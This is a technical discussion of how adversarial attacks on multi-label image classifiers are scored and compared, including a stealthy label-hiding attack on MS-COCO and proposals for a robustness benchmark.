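Suppose an image has three of 20 possible labels, and a model identifies them correctly. If an attack removes one from the prediction, the Hamming loss is only 0.05, recall is 2/3 and exact match is 0. The table compares this with three other attacks on the same image, which also reduce exact match to 0.

| Attack | Hamming loss | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
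| Remove one true label | 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Add one false label | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Hide every label | 0.15 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Show all 20 labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

An attack that makes a classifier predict every label raises Hamming loss far more than one that makes it predict none, but the second attack is worse when measured by recall or F1. Hamming loss also depends on the number of possible labels, since removing one correct label out of 80 possible labels would add only 0.0125 to the loss.

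Exact match has no such ambiguity, but it is very strict. If each of 80 labels independently has a 99% chance of staying correct under attack, all 80 stay correct only 45% of the time. An output that misses only the label "ball" also gets the same score as an empty output.

AutoAttack is hard to copy for multi-label classifiers because an attack can damage their output in more than one way. In multiclass work, an attack on an image either succeeds or fails, so the ensemble can stop at the first success. In multi-label work, one attack may reduce recall the most while another reduces precision the most. Combining the lowest recall with the lowest precision would describe an output that no single perturbation produced, so a benchmark's designers have to choose a score before they can determine which attack was strongest.

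Mean average precision makes the choice harder still, because the most damaging version of one image can depend on the scores of the others.

### An attack that spares the usual scores

*When Measures are Unreliable*, by Sun and colleagues, shows how an attacker can exploit this problem. Suppose an image has the true labels "person", "car", "road" and "traffic light", and the model returns the first three as its top three. An ordinary attack might replace all three with false labels, reducing precision to 0. If the attacker instead replaces only "person" with "traffic light", precision stays at 1 and recall at 3/4, but the system no longer reports the person.

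Let $S$ be the true labels to hide, $Y$ all the true labels, and $f_{[j]}$ the $j$-th highest score on the altered image. The attack minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\|r\|_2^2 + \Big[\max_{s \in S} f_s - f_{[k+1]}\Big]_+ + \Big[f_{[k]} - \min_{y \in Y \setminus S} f_y\Big]_+ ,$$

where $[a]_+$ is $a$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The first bracket pushes the labels in $S$ out of the top $k$, and the second pulls the other true labels into it. The weight $\alpha$ controls the size of the perturbation. Sun and colleagues replace the two brackets with smoother averages, because each bracket depends on only a few scores at a time and gives little gradient to follow.

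The attack was compared with three existing methods on MS-COCO, with the "person" group as the target and $k = 3$. The falls in the table are in percentage points. NDCG is a ranking score that gives more weight to higher positions.

| Attack | Target labels hidden per image | Fall in precision | Fall in mAP | Fall in NDCG | Mean $\ell_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-CW | 1.00 | 46.1 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 1.92 |
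| kFool | 0.65 | 26.4 | 29.1 | 23.0 | 3.06 |
| TkML-AP | 1.00 | 44.7 | 58.6 | 52.1 | 1.58 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.00 | 10.7 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 1.23 |

The new attack hid its target as reliably as the best rival attacks, used a smaller perturbation, and lowered the scores about a quarter as much. But the scores still fell by more than ten points, which is noticeable, and the rival attacks were not designed to protect the scores. The advantage also shrank when there were more labels to hide. With five random targets on NUS-WIDE and $k = 5$, precision fell by 14.2 points, the same as with kFool.

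The attack needs other true labels to take the places of the hidden ones, so Sun and colleagues used only images with at least $k$ true labels besides those hidden. Few images qualify when $k$ is large, and their MS-COCO results for $k = 10$ are consistent with a sample of only 82 images. Their printed definition of top-$k$ accuracy requires every true label to be in the top $k$, which is impossible for these images because each has more than $k$ true labels. The reported results make sense if a prediction instead counts as correct when all its top $k$ labels are true.

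Sun and colleagues present the attack as a way to avoid alerting a defender who monitors performance. Such a defender would need true labels for the incoming images, and most working systems don't have those labels. The result matters more for benchmarks, because a defence could keep a high average precision while failing on the one label the attacker cares about. Reporting recall for each label would expose that failure.

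### Which published figures can be compared

The table summarises the settings of nine multi-label studies, with budgets converted to a 0–1 pixel scale.

| Work | Datasets | Models | Norm and budget | Attack goal | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | VOC 2007, 2012 | Inception v3 | No fixed budget; root mean square about 0.01 for two labels | Flip chosen labels | Share of targets flipped |
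| *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* | VOC 2012 | Inception v3 | $\ell_2$, 0.05 and 0.5 | As many errors as possible | Micro-F1 |
| *MultiGuard* | VOC 2007, MS-COCO, NUS-WIDE | ASL | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Push true labels out of the top $k$ | Certified precision, recall and F1 |
| *When Measures are Unreliable* | VOC 2012, MS-COCO, NUS-WIDE | ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | No fixed budget; mean $\ell_2$ of 0.36–1.10 on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE | Hide chosen labels, keep others in the top $k$ | Fall in ranking scores |
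| Mahmood and Elhamifar | VOC, NUS-WIDE, OpenImages | ML-GCN, ASL, ML-Decoder | $\ell_\infty$, 0.01 or 0.05 | Flip chosen labels consistently | Consistent success rate |
| Liu and colleagues | VOC 2007, 2012, NUS-WIDE, MS-COCO | ML-GCN, ML-LIW | Differs by attack | Show many labels | Success rate |
| *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* | NUS-WIDE, OpenImages | ASL, ML-Decoder | $\ell_\infty$, mostly 0.05 | Flip chosen labels on many images | Success rate |
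| *PatchDEMUX* | VOC 2007, MS-COCO | ResNet, vision transformer | Patch covering 2% of the image | Any error | Certified average precision |
| Lu and colleagues | MS-COCO | CLIP | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 to 4/255 | Change several labels | Top-three F1 |

No two rows match in every column. The closest are the two defences tested at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on VOC. *MultiGuard* guarantees an F1 of 42.6%, while the attackability penalty of Yang, Han and Zhang leaves an F1 of 30% under attack. The higher figure may not mean that *MultiGuard* is the better defence, because it was tested on the 2007 images and always returns three labels, while the other model was tested on the 2012 images and uses a threshold. Image size also affects the comparison, because the same $\ell_2$ change is fainter when spread over more pixels.

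Comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers, because the models and images usually stay the same. They can show that one attack beats another in a particular setting, but not how far the field has advanced from year to year.

### What a benchmark would have to fix

A benchmark would first need a short list of attack goals. Liu and colleagues describe seven that researchers have used, from hiding a single label to reversing all of them. Three could cover most of that range: removing a chosen true label, adding a chosen false one, and causing as many errors as possible. The organisers would also have to publish which labels to attack in each image, because some labels are much easier to flip than others.

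Dai and colleagues offer one way to combine results for attacks with different goals. They divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that any model can reach, then report the average and the lowest ratio. Suppose a defence keeps 60% of labels safe from removal and 20% safe from addition, and the best known figure for each is 80%. Its ratios are 75% and 25%, so it scores 50% on average and 25% at worst. However, a weak defence can still get a high ratio if the best one is also weak. If the best defence keeps only 10% of labels safe, one that keeps 9% gets a ratio of 90%.

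The perturbation budget has to be small enough that every true label stays correct. Croce and colleagues chose budgets that should not change an image's single label, but in a street scene the budget also has to preserve the label of the smallest visible object. A benchmark would also need to specify a fixed image size, at least for $\ell_2$ budgets.

Changing the decision threshold can change robustness results even if the network stays the same. Lowering the threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.3 lowers it by about 0.85 in logits. An attacker then has to lower a true label's logit by 0.85 more to remove the label, but can add a false label by raising its logit by 0.85 less. A defence could therefore look stronger only because its threshold makes the attack used in the test harder.

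Liu and colleagues' two models show how much thresholds may matter. On unaltered MS-COCO images, ML-LIW has an average precision of 0.80 and a micro-F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.91 and 0.78 for ML-GCN. The F1 scores and Hamming losses together imply that ML-LIW finds about 2.7 of the 2.9 true labels per image but adds 6.7 false ones, while ML-GCN misses about 0.8 true labels and adds 0.4 false ones. ML-LIW already predicts too many labels before any attack, which may help explain why even a one-step attack could make it predict more. Setting thresholds by a common rule on unaltered validation images would make such models easier to compare.

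The benchmark could report recall for each label under removal attacks and the rate of false labels under addition attacks. It should also report performance without an attack, for both the defended model and an undefended one of the same design. Bunzel found that multiclass papers rarely include the undefended model. Where one with exactly the same architecture was available, defended models were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on average, depending on the ranking. Bunzel reports clean and attacked performance separately, while Lu and colleagues combine their clean and attacked F1 into a harmonic mean, which is convenient for ranking but hides the accuracy lost to the defense.

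Labeling a test set completely would be expensive but affordable. RobustBench evaluates ImageNet models on 5,000 images. Checking all 80 labels on 5,000 MS-COCO images would take 400,000 yes-or-no decisions, about 6% of the number needed for the training set.

Finally, every defence needs to be tested with attacks designed against it. A system that rejects inconsistent labels should be tested with an attack that keeps them consistent, and one that adds random noise should be tested with an attack that averages the gradient over many noisy copies. RobustBench's entry rules would exclude some of the few multi-label defences that exist. *MultiGuard* breaks the rule against randomness, *PatchDEMUX* defends against patches, which RobustBench lists only as a possible extension, and the detector by Melacci and colleagues can reject an input instead of labelling it. A multi-label benchmark would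 need separate categories for these defences, with only one or two entries in each.
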